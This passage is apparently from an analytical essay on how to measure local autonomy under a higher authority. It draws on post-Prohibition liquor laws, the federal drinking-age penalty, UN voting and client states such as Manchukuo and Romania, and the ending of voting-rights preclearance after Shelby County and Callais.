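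To test the model, the two economists needed to know what every county preferred, including those that had never had a choice. They estimated how religion, income, race and other characteristics affected the decision in counties that did choose. Baptist and Methodist counties tended to be dry and Catholic ones wet. The economists then used these estimates to predict what counties in centralized states would have chosen.

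Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee could check some of the predictions because five states (Alabama, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi and Tennessee) switched to local choice during the period. They predicted the policy correctly in 86.9 percent of 510 cases, while guessing "dry" every time would have been right in 66.7 percent. The main result also supported the model, as a state was 56 percentage points more likely to allow local choice when the minority's strength of feeling was one standard deviation higher.

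This method can estimate what people want without requiring anyone to admit to wanting something forbidden. But it needs free places that resemble the unfree ones, so it wouldn't work if the rule were enforced everywhere. Its estimates could also be wrong if living without a choice had changed people's tastes, although the 86.9 percent figure suggests that this was not a major problem with liquor.

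The liquor study also makes policy diversity harder to interpret. Strong differences in taste came first and helped produce local control, so a researcher who found more varied laws in decentralized states could not attribute all the variety to local control. In the model, the minority gets its way because its representatives have votes to trade. Regions with no say over an enforcer would have nothing to trade, however strongly they felt.

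A county was also more likely to be wet if its neighbours were, perhaps because fewer drunk drivers then came in from next door. *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era* (Arnold and Sieg 2023; journal version 2026) studies the largest state to choose local control. It finds large differences in what voters wanted and significant spillovers between places, but its model still predicts notable gains from letting localities decide.

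### The drinking age

In 1984, when the minimum age for buying alcohol ranged from 18 to 21 across the states, President Reagan signed the National Minimum Drinking Age Act. As Broward College's *Legal Drinking Age* notes, states kept the right to set their own age. But the law required the Secretary of Transportation to withhold highway money from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol or possess it in public. The National Youth Rights Association's *The National Minimum Drinking Age Act* gives the rate as 5 percent in fiscal year 1987 and 10 percent after that. An October 1984 estimate put Alabama's loss at $11.8 million in the first year and $23.6 million in the second.

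| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Reagan signs the Act |
| January 1985 | Arizona's new age of 21 takes effect |
| October 1986 | The 5 percent penalty begins |
| June 1987 | The Supreme Court upholds the Act |
| 1987 | Louisiana adopts 21, with a loophole |
| October 1987 | The penalty rises to 10 percent |
| 1988 | Wyoming becomes the last state to adopt 21 |
| After September 1988 | States can no longer recover withheld money |

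Waiting became much more expensive for states after 30 September 1988. Under the original Act, a state that complied late would get back all the money withheld from it, as the amendment notes on OpenJurist show. Congress changed this in 1986 so that states permanently lost any money withheld after that date. Congress also made compliance easier for politicians to defend. A clause in OpenJurist's *23 USC 158* let states exempt people who were already 18 and could already drink legally, so nobody had to lose a right they had been using.

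South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued the federal government, arguing that the Constitution left alcohol to the states. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, upheld the law "even if Congress may not regulate drinking ages directly". Congress could attach conditions to its money if they met certain requirements, including a connection to a national purpose. Dinan's *South Dakota v. Dole* explains that the incentive could not be so strong that pressure became compulsion. The Court thought the loss of 5 percent of certain highway grants was well short of compulsion and called it "relatively mild encouragement" (quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)*).

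In her dissent, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that Congress could insist that a highway be safe when it paid for one. But she denied that it could use the money to change other parts of a state's social and economic life that were only slightly connected with roads.

Other explanations for the uniform drinking age are weak. Not every state wanted 21, since some still had lower ages in 1984. Competition would have favoured lower ages, because a state that served 18-year-olds could take customers from its neighbours. Imitation may have persuaded some states, but it can't explain why the reluctant ones gave in just as the penalties grew. Wyoming's government was open about why it gave in. Cowboy State Daily's *Last Call* (2025) quotes the governor's spokesman as saying, "We don't like to be blackmailed by the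 Federal Government."

Louisiana raised its drinking age to 21 in 1987 but, according to VinePair's *ANIMATED MAP*, protected bar owners from prosecution for serving people aged 18 to 20. The legislature closed this loophole in 1995. The state's supreme court struck down the ban on those sales in 1996, then reversed itself three months later, after an uproar that included fears of losing $17 million in highway money. A researcher who coded only the statutory age would have put Louisiana at 21 throughout and missed the state's eight years of resistance to the federal standard.

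### Was it a free bargain?

Arguably, the states simply made a deal. Congress offered money on certain terms, and each state decided that the money was worth more than its lower drinking age. Alabama, with about four million people, would have lost only about $6 per person in 1988, so a state that cared deeply about its lower age could have afforded to keep it. The states may also have wanted a common rule that none could achieve alone, since teenagers could drive to a state with a lower age, drink there and drive home. If so, Congress solved a problem for the states, much as it had with child labour in Scharpf's example.

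The argument shows that states preferred a drinking age of 21 with the money to a lower age without it, but not that they preferred 21 itself. Whether the offer was generous depends on the baseline. A state that accepted was better off than it would have been with no federal road programme, but every state that wanted a lower age was worse off than under the same programme without the condition. The second comparison seems the right one, because the states already had that programme when Congress added the condition. Drivers in every state were also funding it through federal fuel taxes, which they would go on paying even if their state refused.

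Both sides are probably partly right. Most states willingly gave up a policy they didn't value very highly to avoid the penalty, but they also lost practical control of a matter that the law still left to them. A penalty that the Supreme Court called mild removed all formal differences between the states' policies within four years, which should worry anyone designing an enforcer.

States can resist much larger financial incentives when people feel more strongly about the policy. In 2012 the Supreme Court left each state free to decide whether to expand Medicaid, and Washington offered large sums to those that did. In 2022, twelve states were still refusing, ten of which had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. The comparison isn't exact, because the offer mostly concerned new money. But it suggests that policy differences survive best where people feel strongly, and that an authority could erase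 them on many smaller matters without much resistance.

Congress also had to put its demand in a statute, with a financial penalty and a deadline, which let South Dakota sue and Wyoming complain. An authority whose wishes the states could guess would not need to publish a demand. Drinking ages might still rise to 21 over the same four years, but researchers would have far more trouble ruling out that the states had changed their minds.

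### Adding wishes to the measure

For a measure of diversity to say anything about autonomy, it has to include what each place wants and what the authority would like it to do. One simple way to combine them is to calculate the pull on each policy:

pull = (policy chosen − policy wanted) / (policy the authority prefers − policy wanted)

For a state that wants a drinking age of 19 when the federal government prefers 21, the pull is 1 if the state adopts 21, 0.5 if it adopts 20, and 0 if it stays at 19. A state that already wanted 21 is excluded because the formula would divide by zero.

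A shift in one policy towards the authority's preference could have many causes, so researchers would need to average such shifts over many policies. A permanent authority's preferences may never change, but they will be strong on some subjects and weak on others. Imitation and competition should affect both kinds of subject, so if places moved towards the authority's preference mainly where it was known to care, that would point to pressure. Researchers would have to leave out policies that the mandate openly restricts. Where nobody enforces a law, as with Louisiana's, they would have to record what people actually did instead of what the law said.

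State drinking-age laws in 1984 are a reasonable but imperfect guide to the policies states wanted. New evidence that a higher drinking age prevented road deaths may have changed some minds by 1988, in which case the measure would overstate federal influence.

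## Voting records, legal tests and archives of client states

A great power, unlike Congress with the drinking age, can ask a weaker state for something in private, and both governments may later deny any pressure. The weaker state's public actions are easier to find. Every member of the United Nations General Assembly has one vote, and the roll calls since 1946 show how nearly every government voted on many subjects.

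### From roll calls to positions

The simplest measure is an agreement score. Two states get one point for each resolution on which they vote the same way, half a point when only one of them abstains, and nothing when they take opposite sides. The score is the average. S-scores, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced in 1999, put much the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. In their simplest form, a yes counts as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no as 3:

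S = 1 − 2 × (total distance between the two states' votes / largest possible total)

Suppose two states vote alike on six of ten resolutions, one of them abstains on two, and they oppose each other on two. Their agreement score is 0.7. The total distance is 6 out of a possible 20, so S is 0.4.

Both scores depend on which issues the Assembly votes on. Suppose two states always agree about development and never about the Middle East. Their agreement score is 0.8 in a year with eight votes on development and two on the Middle East, but 0.5 in a year with five of each, even though neither government has changed its position.

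Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, tried to remove this problem. They gave every state a position for each year from 1946 to 2012 on a single dimension, which reflects its attitude to the American-led liberal order. On each resolution, a state's leaning is:

leaning = β × position + random error

The state votes one way if its leaning is above an upper cut-off, the other way if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. β measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the dimension. If β is 1, the cut-offs are −0.5 and 0.5, and the error follows a standard normal curve, then a state at 1 votes with the liberal side 69 percent of the time, abstains 24 percent of the time and votes against it 7 percent of the time. A state at 0 has a 31 percent chance of voting for each side. The Assembly passes some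 resolutions year after year in nearly the same words, and Bailey and colleagues used information like this to keep the scale comparable over time.

Analyzing votes along a single dimension may hide a government that departs from its patron on only one subject. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, therefore looked for a second dimension. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, instead studied the indirect patterns among states that comparisons of pairs leave out. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe a state's preferences.

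That admission matters more here than the choice of method. In the tolerance model, an actor who wants 9 and settles for 5 is recorded at 5 in any of these datasets. Researchers call the result an ideal point, but it reflects how the government acts under any pressure it faces. Governments also skip votes on purpose, and analysts commonly drop those absences, which could be the only trace of a state that was afraid both to defy its patron and to support it.

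### Compliance or consensus

Richardson's *Political Compliance and U.S. Trade Dominance* (1976) tested whether countries that depended on trade with the United States voted as it wished. In the mid-1960s these countries, especially those in the Americas, voted with the United States more often than others did. But the extra agreement appeared only on votes that set the United States against the Soviet Union. This looks like compliance on the matters the patron cared about most, which is the pattern the pull measure is meant to detect. The same pattern would appear if these governments shared Washington's fear of communism but none of its other views.

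Richardson then extended the work to cover 1950 to 1973 and concluded that dependence did not necessarily keep these countries compliant. In 1980 he and Charles Kegley followed trade dependence and voting over time. They still treated agreement as something a weak state gives in return for trade.

Bruce Moon (1983) disputed that interpretation in *The Foreign Policy of the Dependent State*, which set out two ways a weak state might come to reflect a strong one's preferences. In the bargaining account, the weak government gives up its own wishes in exchange for aid and trade. In the other, dependence changes the weak state from within, so the people who govern it already see the world much as the patron does.

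The two accounts differ on when votes should change. If governments vote in exchange for aid and trade, their votes should change when aid and trade do, even under the same leaders. If they vote from shared belief, their votes should stay steady while aid rises and falls, and change when the leaders do. A comparison of many countries in one period, such as Richardson's of the mid-1960s, cannot distinguish the two accounts. In *Consensus or Compliance?* (1985), Moon found that changes of regime, not bargaining, explained changes in foreign policy.

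In 1986 the Reagan administration announced that it would tie foreign aid to voting in the Assembly, which created something closer to an experiment. *U.S. Foreign Aid and U.N. Voting* (Kegley and Hook, 1991) compared aid and votes before and after the announcement. One of its methods, a cross-lagged path model, tests whether earlier aid predicts later votes and whether earlier votes predict later aid. None of the methods produced statistical evidence of a relationship.

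Their result is evidence against the idea that the announcement bought votes. It is weaker evidence that American aid had no influence, because recipients might have taken Washington's wishes into account long before 1986 and found nothing new in the threat, or they might not have believed it. A 2008 study by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, however, covered 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that American aid bought votes, mainly when it came as grants or general budget support that recipients could spend freely.

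David Carter and Randall Stone's *Democracy and Multilateralism* (2015) uses a statistical model of the bargain to estimate three things that can't be observed directly: how a government would like to vote, how vulnerable it is to a loss of aid, and how credible the American threat to cut that aid is. Democracies vote with the United States more than autocracies do. According to the estimates, poor democracies do so because the threat to their aid is more credible, not because they share American values. They are more opposed to American positions than autocracies are, and readier to take symbolic stands that may lose them aid.

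A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a government values voting its own way at v and its aid at a, and q is the probability that it will lose the aid if it defies its patron. It votes with the patron if q × a is greater than v. A democracy with v = 3, a = 20 and q = 0.2 compares 4 with 3 and gives in. An autocracy with v = 1, a = 20 and q = 0.02 compares 0.4 with 1 and votes as it likes. The democracy therefore looks friendlier to the patron even though it objects more strongly. This conclusion depends on the model, since a different account of how governments weigh aid against votes would imply different hidden preferences from the same roll calls.

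A change in the United States' vote on Ukraine allows a rough version of the preference-shift test. In February 2023 it voted for a UN General Assembly resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, it voted against a resolution with a similar purpose. The Marshall Islands and Palau, which rely on the United States for their defence and for large grants, also switched from yes to no. So did Haiti, Hungary and Israel. Most NATO members also depend on American protection, but they voted yes both times.

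The wording of the two resolutions differed, and Hungary's government had its own reasons to be friendlier to Moscow. It is hard to think of another cause for the two Pacific states' switch. Niger also switched, but only after a July 2023 coup brought in officers who turned to Russia for military help, the kind of change Moon's account predicts. The episode suggests that compliance and consensus both occur, and that dependence alone does not reliably predict which governments will follow their patron.

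### Choosing who governs

If a weak state's policy changes only when its leaders do, as Moon's finding suggests, a patron can get the policy it wants by influencing who leads. David Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024) goes beyond the indices of American hierarchy described earlier to examine how patrons do this.

In Lake's account, a great power looks for a group inside the weaker state whose wishes are already close to its own. It gives that group money, arms or protection, which the group uses to win or keep power. Once in office, the group adopts the policies it wanted anyway. The great power doesn't have to threaten it, and the group's leaders can truthfully say that they are following their own convictions. Their domestic opponents, who would have governed differently, lose out and have reason to resent the great power.

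Lake applies this to Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century, to Western Europe after 1945 and to the Arab Middle East more recently. In Western Europe the friendly group was large and its aims were close to those of most voters, so the public gave up little under American support. In the other two regions the friendly groups were narrow, and the gap between what rulers and the public wanted was much wider.

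Suppose a patron wants a policy of 4, and two factions in a client state want 5 and 9. The patron's help increases the share of time that the first faction governs from 30 percent to 90 percent.

| | Share of time the faction wanting 5 governs | Average policy | Average distance between each government's wish and its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 30% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Support for the faction wanting 5 | 90% | 5.4 | 0 |

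The patron has moved average policy by 2.4 points without pulling any government away from its own preferences. Every test that compares a government's conduct with those preferences will therefore give a perfect score for autonomy, and ministers who answered a survey honestly would confirm that there was no pull.

A preference-shift test could also fail if researchers did not wait long enough. When the patron's ideal policy moves from 4 to 10, the faction in power stays at 5 and looks independent. The patron then moves its money to the other faction, the government falls, and policy goes to 9. The patron had power in Nagel's sense throughout, because a change in its preferences changes the outcome, but the effect comes through a change of government that may take years.

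The baseline must therefore account for who would have governed without the patron. Sometimes this is fairly clear. Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, fell in 1954 after the CIA organised and armed an invasion against him, so his successor's anti-communism, however sincere, is weak evidence of Guatemalan autonomy. No one can be sure when a patron gives a small advantage to a party that might have won anyway. Comparing a government's positions with its citizens' views instead of with its own record would help, since indirect rule through a narrow group should produce a wide gap between government and citizens. But American states often ignore their own majorities without a patron, so a wide gap is a reason to look for outside help, not proof of it.

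An enforcer could select leaders with much less effort than the CIA needed. It might only have to give one candidate in each of several elections slightly better advice or publicity, and each winner would then govern freely.

### When the law calls a state a puppet

International lawyers have to decide whether an entity that calls itself a state really is one. James Crawford's *The Creation of States in International Law*, first published in 1979, treats independence as the central requirement and divides it into formal and actual independence. A state is formally independent when its own authorities hold the powers of government and no other state has a legal right to exercise them at its own discretion. It is actually independent when those authorities have at least a minimum of real power.

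A state can be tiny, poor, allied to a great power and host to foreign bases, and still be legally independent. For Crawford, foreign influence defeats actual independence only when a foreign government systematically and permanently overrides the state's own decisions on a wide range of important matters. He also made the burden of proof depend on the state's history. Lawyers presume that an established state is independent, and look harder at a new one created by foreign force.

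The legal test of formal independence is narrower than a test of substantive autonomy. Most client states pass it easily, including some whose governments would not dare to leave their patron's alliance. But it is stricter about formal rights. If an enforcer had a legal right to intervene on two or three listed matters, the state might remain formally independent, much as it does when bound by a treaty. If the enforcer were entitled to decide the limits of its own mandate, it would have the kind of discretion that Crawford counts against formal independence.

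Manchukuo is the best-documented case of a state that lacked actual independence. On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a section of a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, north-eastern China, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The army then occupied the region. By March 1932 a new government had declared Manchuria independent of China, as Manchukuo, and made Pu Yi, the last Chinese emperor, its head. The League of Nations sent a commission led by Britain's Earl of Lytton, with one member each from France, Germany, Italy and the United States.

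The League of Nations' *Situation in Manchuria* (1932) covers how the new government began, who ran it and what the inhabitants thought of it. The commissioners, who spent about six weeks in Manchuria, found that a group of Japanese civil and military officials had conceived and organised the independence movement, using the names of certain Chinese figures and taking advantage of minorities who had grievances against the old rulers. Chinese ministers headed many departments, but Japanese officials and advisers directed the administration. At first some of them acted with a good deal of freedom, even from Tokyo. Later they increasingly had to follow official Japanese policy, because the government depended on Japan's troops and a Japanese company managed its railways.

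The commissioners also asked directly whether the state would have existed without Japan. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quoted their finding that it "could not have been formed" without Japanese troops and the work of Japanese officials. They concluded that no genuine and spontaneous independence movement had created it.

In a detailed reply, the Japanese Government named Chinese politicians who had wanted a separate Manchuria before 1931. It argued that declarations of independence had begun within eight days of the explosion, too soon for Japanese officials to have arranged them, and that on 26 September two Japanese ministers had forbidden their officials to take part. Its most interesting argument was that the troops had created an opportunity and local people had taken it, just as people on other continents had won independence with the help of foreign forces without anyone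 questioning the result.

That last point is logically correct. A state may need foreign troops even if its people want it. Bangladesh probably needed the Indian army to win independence from Pakistan in December 1971, and few people call it a puppet. Crawford's discussion of puppet states suggests other things to check.

| Sign of a puppet state | Manchukuo | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign force created it | Japan occupied the region first | India defeated Pakistan's army there |
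| Most inhabitants did not support it | Nearly all letters to the commission were hostile | A party seeking self-rule won 160 of 162 contested local seats in 1970 |
| A foreign state directed important decisions | Japanese officials controlled the administration | Indian troops left within months |
| Foreigners held key posts | Japanese did | Bangladeshis did |

The Bangladeshi election is especially good evidence because it was held a year before India intervened, much as Frankfurt's man had made his decision before anyone threatened him. Manchuria had held no such vote. The declarations in Mukden and Kirin on 26 September 1931 came after the Japanese army had moved into both cities, and their speed is at least as consistent with advance planning as with spontaneity.

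Opinion under occupation was much harder to judge. The commission received 1,550 letters, all but two of them hostile to the new regime. The Japanese Government pointed out that this was about one letter for every 20,000 inhabitants and that thousands had attended meetings in favour of independence. The letters were not a random sample. *The Manchurian Incident, the League of Nations* (Yoshizawa, 2007) retells a local account that a banker named Gong Tianmin had urged young Christians to write them.

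Criticizing the regime to the commissioners was much riskier than praising it. Japanese or Manchukuo officials presented most of the delegations that praised the regime, while critics had to meet the commissioners in secret. Lytton said afterwards that these critics had risked their lives. According to *Portrayal of the Lytton Commission in the film*, he had complained to his wife that the commissioners were being "treated as prisoners" in Mukden. When criticism is so much more dangerous than praise, a few hundred critics can be better evidence than a crowd of supporters, and the commissioners were right to weigh them that way.

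The League adopted the commission's findings in February 1933. Only Japan voted against them, and it then announced that it would leave the League. The findings did not free Manchuria, but the commission's test had worked. It depended on conditions that a permanent enforcer would remove. The commissioners came from outside the region and went home afterwards, and they could compare Manchuria with what it had been seven months earlier. If an enforcer had always been there, every government would exist only because the enforcer tolerated it, so asking whether a government could have arisen without the enforcer would not distinguish the free ones from the puppets.

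### Romania's two records

Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, but often defied Moscow in foreign affairs. In 1963 it broke with the Soviet bloc in the General Assembly by voting for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In 1964 its ruling party declared that every communist party could choose its own path. Romania established relations with West Germany in January 1967 and refused to break with Israel months later. In August 1968 its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, publicly condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

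Romania stayed orthodox at home, with one-party rule, a large secret police force and tight state control of the economy. After the Soviet invasion of 1956, Hungary's government followed Moscow abroad but loosened economic controls at home. Romania would therefore look freer than Hungary to a researcher who studied only UN votes, but less free to one who studied shops and farms.

Romania's leaders may have kept strict party control at home so that Moscow would tolerate their independent diplomacy. The Soviet army had invaded Czechoslovakia after its government relaxed censorship, even though that government had promised to stay in the Pact, so Romanian leaders had reason to think that Moscow cared more about party control than about diplomacy. Or they may have wanted party control for its own sake. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms provide a test, because after 1985 Moscow itself wanted more openness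 and an obedient Romania would have relaxed its controls. Ceaușescu refused. In August 1989, shortly before Soviet enforcement in the region ended, he urged the other Pact governments to keep the opposition movement Solidarity from leading Poland's government. His orthodoxy was evidently his own choice, though millions of Romanians had no say in it.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that Romania's quarrel with Moscow was staged to deceive the West. Refuting him requires records of private meetings, because Romania's public votes are what a patron would have arranged to make its client look independent. In *The Warsaw Pact Reconsidered* (2015), Laurien Crump used archives from several member states and found real and repeated conflict in private. Romanian leaders used the split between Moscow and Beijing, and the Pact's own meetings, to block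 Soviet proposals and gain more freedom to act.

Some of the boldest moves left no public trace. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, revealed one in 1995. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, Romania's foreign minister privately told the American secretary of state that Romania would stay neutral if similar Soviet actions started a nuclear war, and asked the United States not to target it by mistake. At the time, every public document still described Romania as a loyal Soviet ally in such a war.

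Other records show how far leaders thought they could safely go. *Romania and the Warsaw Pact* (2004), by Dennis Deletant and Mihail Ionescu, draws on Romanian files. Three days after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Ceaușescu met the Yugoslav leader Tito near the border to find out what help he could expect. Tito urged caution and said that any Romanian troops who retreated into Yugoslavia would have to give up their weapons. Ceaușescu soon softened his public criticism of the invasion, and he never announced that Romania was leaving the Pact, as Imre Nagy had done for Hungary in 1956. A voting record would include Romania's condemnation of the invasion, but not the conversation that persuaded Ceaușescu to go no further.

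Minutes can also be misleading. Officials who feared Ceaușescu had reason to agree with him in meetings, so a unanimous discussion may show obedience rather than a shared estimate of Soviet intentions. Leaders may also exaggerate an outside threat to silence rivals. Archives are most convincing when several governments kept separate accounts of the same meeting, or when a leader rejects an option he plainly wanted and cites the risk as his reason.

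Archives of client states open late because the people named in them can still be harmed. When Gong and eight others compiled a booklet of evidence for Lytton, they signed it, but the copy that Yoshizawa saw in Geneva no longer contained their names. Many governments close diplomatic files for decades for similar reasons. A client state has a further reason to keep its files closed, since they may show the patron how much it had been hiding. Historians could study the Romanian party's records properly only after the regime had fallen, and by then the Soviet Union could no longer punish anyone for what was in them.

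Romanian leaders could plan their defiance in private because the Soviets didn't hear everything they said. In late 1964 the Romanians asked the KGB to withdraw its advisers so that the Soviets would hear even less. Communities that expected an enforcer to read every file and overhear every meeting could not plan in private. They would have little reason to write down a policy they did not dare to adopt, so their archives might show no more dissent than their votes.

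## What happened when enforcers withdrew

A policy that nobody dared to write down may leave no trace in archives. If the authority leaves, people can adopt that policy openly, and researchers can compare their conduct before and after the withdrawal. This comparison is the closest researchers can come to measuring displacement directly.

The best-studied withdrawal happened in the United States. Under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, places with a history of keeping Black citizens from voting needed federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any election rule, from the site of a polling station to a map of districts. By 2013 the requirement covered nine whole states, most of them in the South, and parts of six others. That June, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Shelby County v. Holder* that the formula for choosing these places was out of date. Congress could have replaced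 it but did not, so preclearance stopped almost everywhere at once.

### Half a million proposals

The Justice Department rarely objected to proposed changes. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that the department reviewed 556,268 of them between 1965 and 2013. It objected to about 2,300 of the roughly 400,000 it reviewed between 1982 and 2005, or 0.6 percent. But the covered governments may have stopped proposing changes they expected federal lawyers to reject. Komisarchik and White note that even a fall in submissions could mean that states had absorbed the federal standard.

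Federal oversight may also have influenced conduct that nobody had to submit for approval. In 2012 researchers sent voters' questions to local election officials and found ethnic discrimination in how they responded, except in places under preclearance. A similar study after the *Shelby* ruling found that those places no longer differed from the rest of the country. Two separate studies can't prove that the ruling caused the change, but it is what we would expect if federal oversight had made officials more careful in general. If that is what happened, the shadow of hierarchy, which people usually see as a drawback, made officials treat citizens more fairly.

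### What the states did next

Texas passed a strict photo-identification law for voters in 2011. According to the Brennan Center, a think tank that campaigns for voting rights and opposed the law in court, experts estimated that more than 600,000 registered voters lacked an acceptable document. A federal court refused to approve the law in 2012 because Texas could not show that it was nondiscriminatory. Within hours of the *Shelby* ruling, the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, announced that the law would take effect immediately. Mississippi and Alabama also began to enforce photo-identification laws that preclearance had delayed.

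North Carolina is more informative than Texas, which had already shown what it wanted before the ruling by passing its law and going to court for it. North Carolina's legislators were considering a fairly narrow identification bill when the ruling came, and they then widened it to cut early voting, end same-day registration and restrict several other practices that made voting easier. A state senate leader said they could now go ahead with the "full bill", which suggests that they had been holding back. A record of federal objections would not have included the wider bill, because the legislature had not sent it to Washington.

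These are striking cases, but identification laws were spreading in other states too. Researchers use a method called difference-in-differences to subtract the general trend:

effect = change in affected places − change in unaffected places

Suppose 30 percent of covered states had a photo-identification law before the ruling and 80 percent had one afterwards, while the share in other states rose from 20 to 30 percent. The effect of the ruling is 50 − 10, or 40 percentage points, but only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers can't check it directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the ruling.

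Komisarchik and White found that Shelby County v. Holder, the 2013 Supreme Court ruling that freed covered states from needing federal approval to change their voting laws, made those states 44 percentage points more likely to have a photo-identification law in force. Nearly all of them already had some kind of identification law, so the ruling did not make them more likely to have one, but they made their requirements stricter.

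The evidence on local administration is weaker. Covered counties appeared to remove about 2 percent more of their registered voters from the rolls than they otherwise would have, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. Their number of poll workers per voter rose slightly relative to other counties, mainly in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted staffing everywhere. So the clearest change was in the kinds of laws that Washington had openly blocked.

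### The dispute about turnout

Researchers have also tested whether the new rules kept people from voting. Komisarchik and White compared counties across the country. Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*, compared census blocks, often the size of a city block, in and around the fully covered states. In March 2024 the Brennan Center compared formerly covered counties with others weighted to resemble them. Cirillo and Milyo (2026), in *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference?*, used a large survey whose organisers check respondents against voting records.

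| Study | Elections | How it measures turnout | Change after *Shelby* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komisarchik and White | 2008–2020 | Share of adult citizens who voted | Black-white gap 0.7 points wider, not clearly different from zero |
| Billings and colleagues | 2006–2018 | Share of registered voters who voted | Turnout about 1 point lower in blocks with more Black residents, relative to blocks with none |
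| Brennan Center | 2008–2022 | Share of adult citizens who voted | Black-white gap about 2 points wider on average, and 5 points wider by 2022 |
| Cirillo and Milyo | 2008–2024 | Validated votes of survey respondents | No evidence of harm to minority turnout |

The results are closer than they look. The first estimate in the table has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a rough 95 percent range runs from a gap 2.3 points wider to one 0.9 points narrower. The Brennan Center's average of 2 points falls just inside that range.

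Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how much weight each county gets. *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller 2025) summarizes the academic version of the Brennan Center's finding. Komisarchik and White attribute their disagreement with an earlier draft of that work mainly to their weighting counties by population, which the draft did not do.

Suppose one urban county has 90,000 Black citizens and nine rural counties have 1,000 each. If the gap grows by 5 points in each rural county and doesn't change in the urban one, the average growth is 4.5 points when counties are weighted equally, but only about 0.5 points when they are weighted by their number of Black citizens. Morris and Miller do find weaker effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, where local officials worked hard to keep voting accessible.

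Weighting counties by population is right for estimating how many fewer people voted because of the ruling. It also reduces the influence of small counties, where researchers are most likely to misjudge voters' race. But each county runs its own elections, so a researcher who wants to know how many governments changed their conduct has good reason to weight counties equally.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose a county has 100 Black citizens, of whom 80 are registered and 48 vote. Officials then remove ten people from the rolls, three of whom would have voted. Turnout among registered voters rises from 60 to 64 percent, while turnout among citizens falls from 48 to 45 percent. Billings and colleagues could not detect this kind of loss because they studied only people on the 2020 rolls, which omitted anyone officials had already removed.

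The results also depend on the years studied. In the Brennan Center's data, the Black-white gap grew by 11 points between 2012 and 2022 in formerly covered counties and by 6 points in similar counties elsewhere. Votebeat's *Shelby County decision widened racial gap in voter turnout, new study finds* reports that the Center therefore attributes about half of the growth in covered counties to the ruling. Data that end in 2020 leave out the last and largest part of that growth. But the survey study runs to 2024 and still finds no harm, so including later elections does not resolve the disagreement. However, surveys include few people from the small rural counties where the effect may be strongest.

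The best evidence for a real effect is that it appeared in the counties where ending preclearance should have mattered most if preclearance had been restraining some governments. Billings and colleagues found the effect mostly in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations, where restrictive rules would do most to change election results. The Brennan Center found that the Black-white gap grew by a further 1.8 points in counties where the federal government had earlier objected to a proposed change. Most of the evidence fits a small average effect concentrated in certain places, though an average effect of zero remains possible.

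Changes in law measure autonomy better than changes in turnout, because governments chose the laws and voters decided whether to vote. Voters may also respond to a restrictive law by trying harder to vote, which would leave turnout unchanged even though the government's behavior had changed considerably. There is little evidence of such countermobilization after *Shelby*. Komisarchik and White found only slight signs of it, and Cirillo and Milyo found none.

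### Louisiana's second district

After the *Shelby* ruling, voters could still sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act over a discriminatory law once a state had adopted it, and in 2016 a federal appeals court used Section 2 to strike down North Carolina's law. States had more freedom after 2013 but still had reason to fear the courts, so the changes that researchers measured may be smaller than a complete withdrawal would have produced.

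The Supreme Court has since weakened Section 2 as well. In 2021 it made ordinary voting rules harder to challenge. In April 2026 it went further in *Louisiana v. Callais*, holding that a state breaks Section 2 only when the evidence strongly suggests that it discriminated on purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling* counts this as the third time in 13 years that the Court has narrowed a key part of the Act.

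The case is also an unusually detailed example of an anticipated reaction. In 2022 a federal judge found that Louisiana's congressional map probably broke the law because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. The legislature then drew one. The U.S. Supreme Court said the state "quite reasonably anticipated" that the judge would otherwise impose a different map, under which an incumbent would lose her seat. Louisiana therefore behaved like the actor in the tolerance model.

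Louisiana's legislature approved a map without the second majority-Black district one month after the ruling removed the threat, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). The state had one majority-Black district before the threat, two under it and one afterwards, which is very strong evidence that the threat was the reason for the second district.

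The ruling's effect on other states is harder to isolate. NPR's *How predominantly Black areas in 6 states have been split up* (2026) describes new maps in Texas, Florida, Louisiana, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina that absorb Black communities into mostly white districts. But President Trump had started the wider redistricting fight in 2025, so some states were already redrawing their maps before the Court ruled.

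The maps also changed election results less than their designers had hoped. WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans fell short of the gains they expected in four of six Southern states, partly because Black turnout was very high. Wang's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* reports that the number of Black members of the House of Representatives will fall only from 63 to 60. Looking only at who won the seats would miss most of what the state governments did.

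### Eastern Europe in 1989

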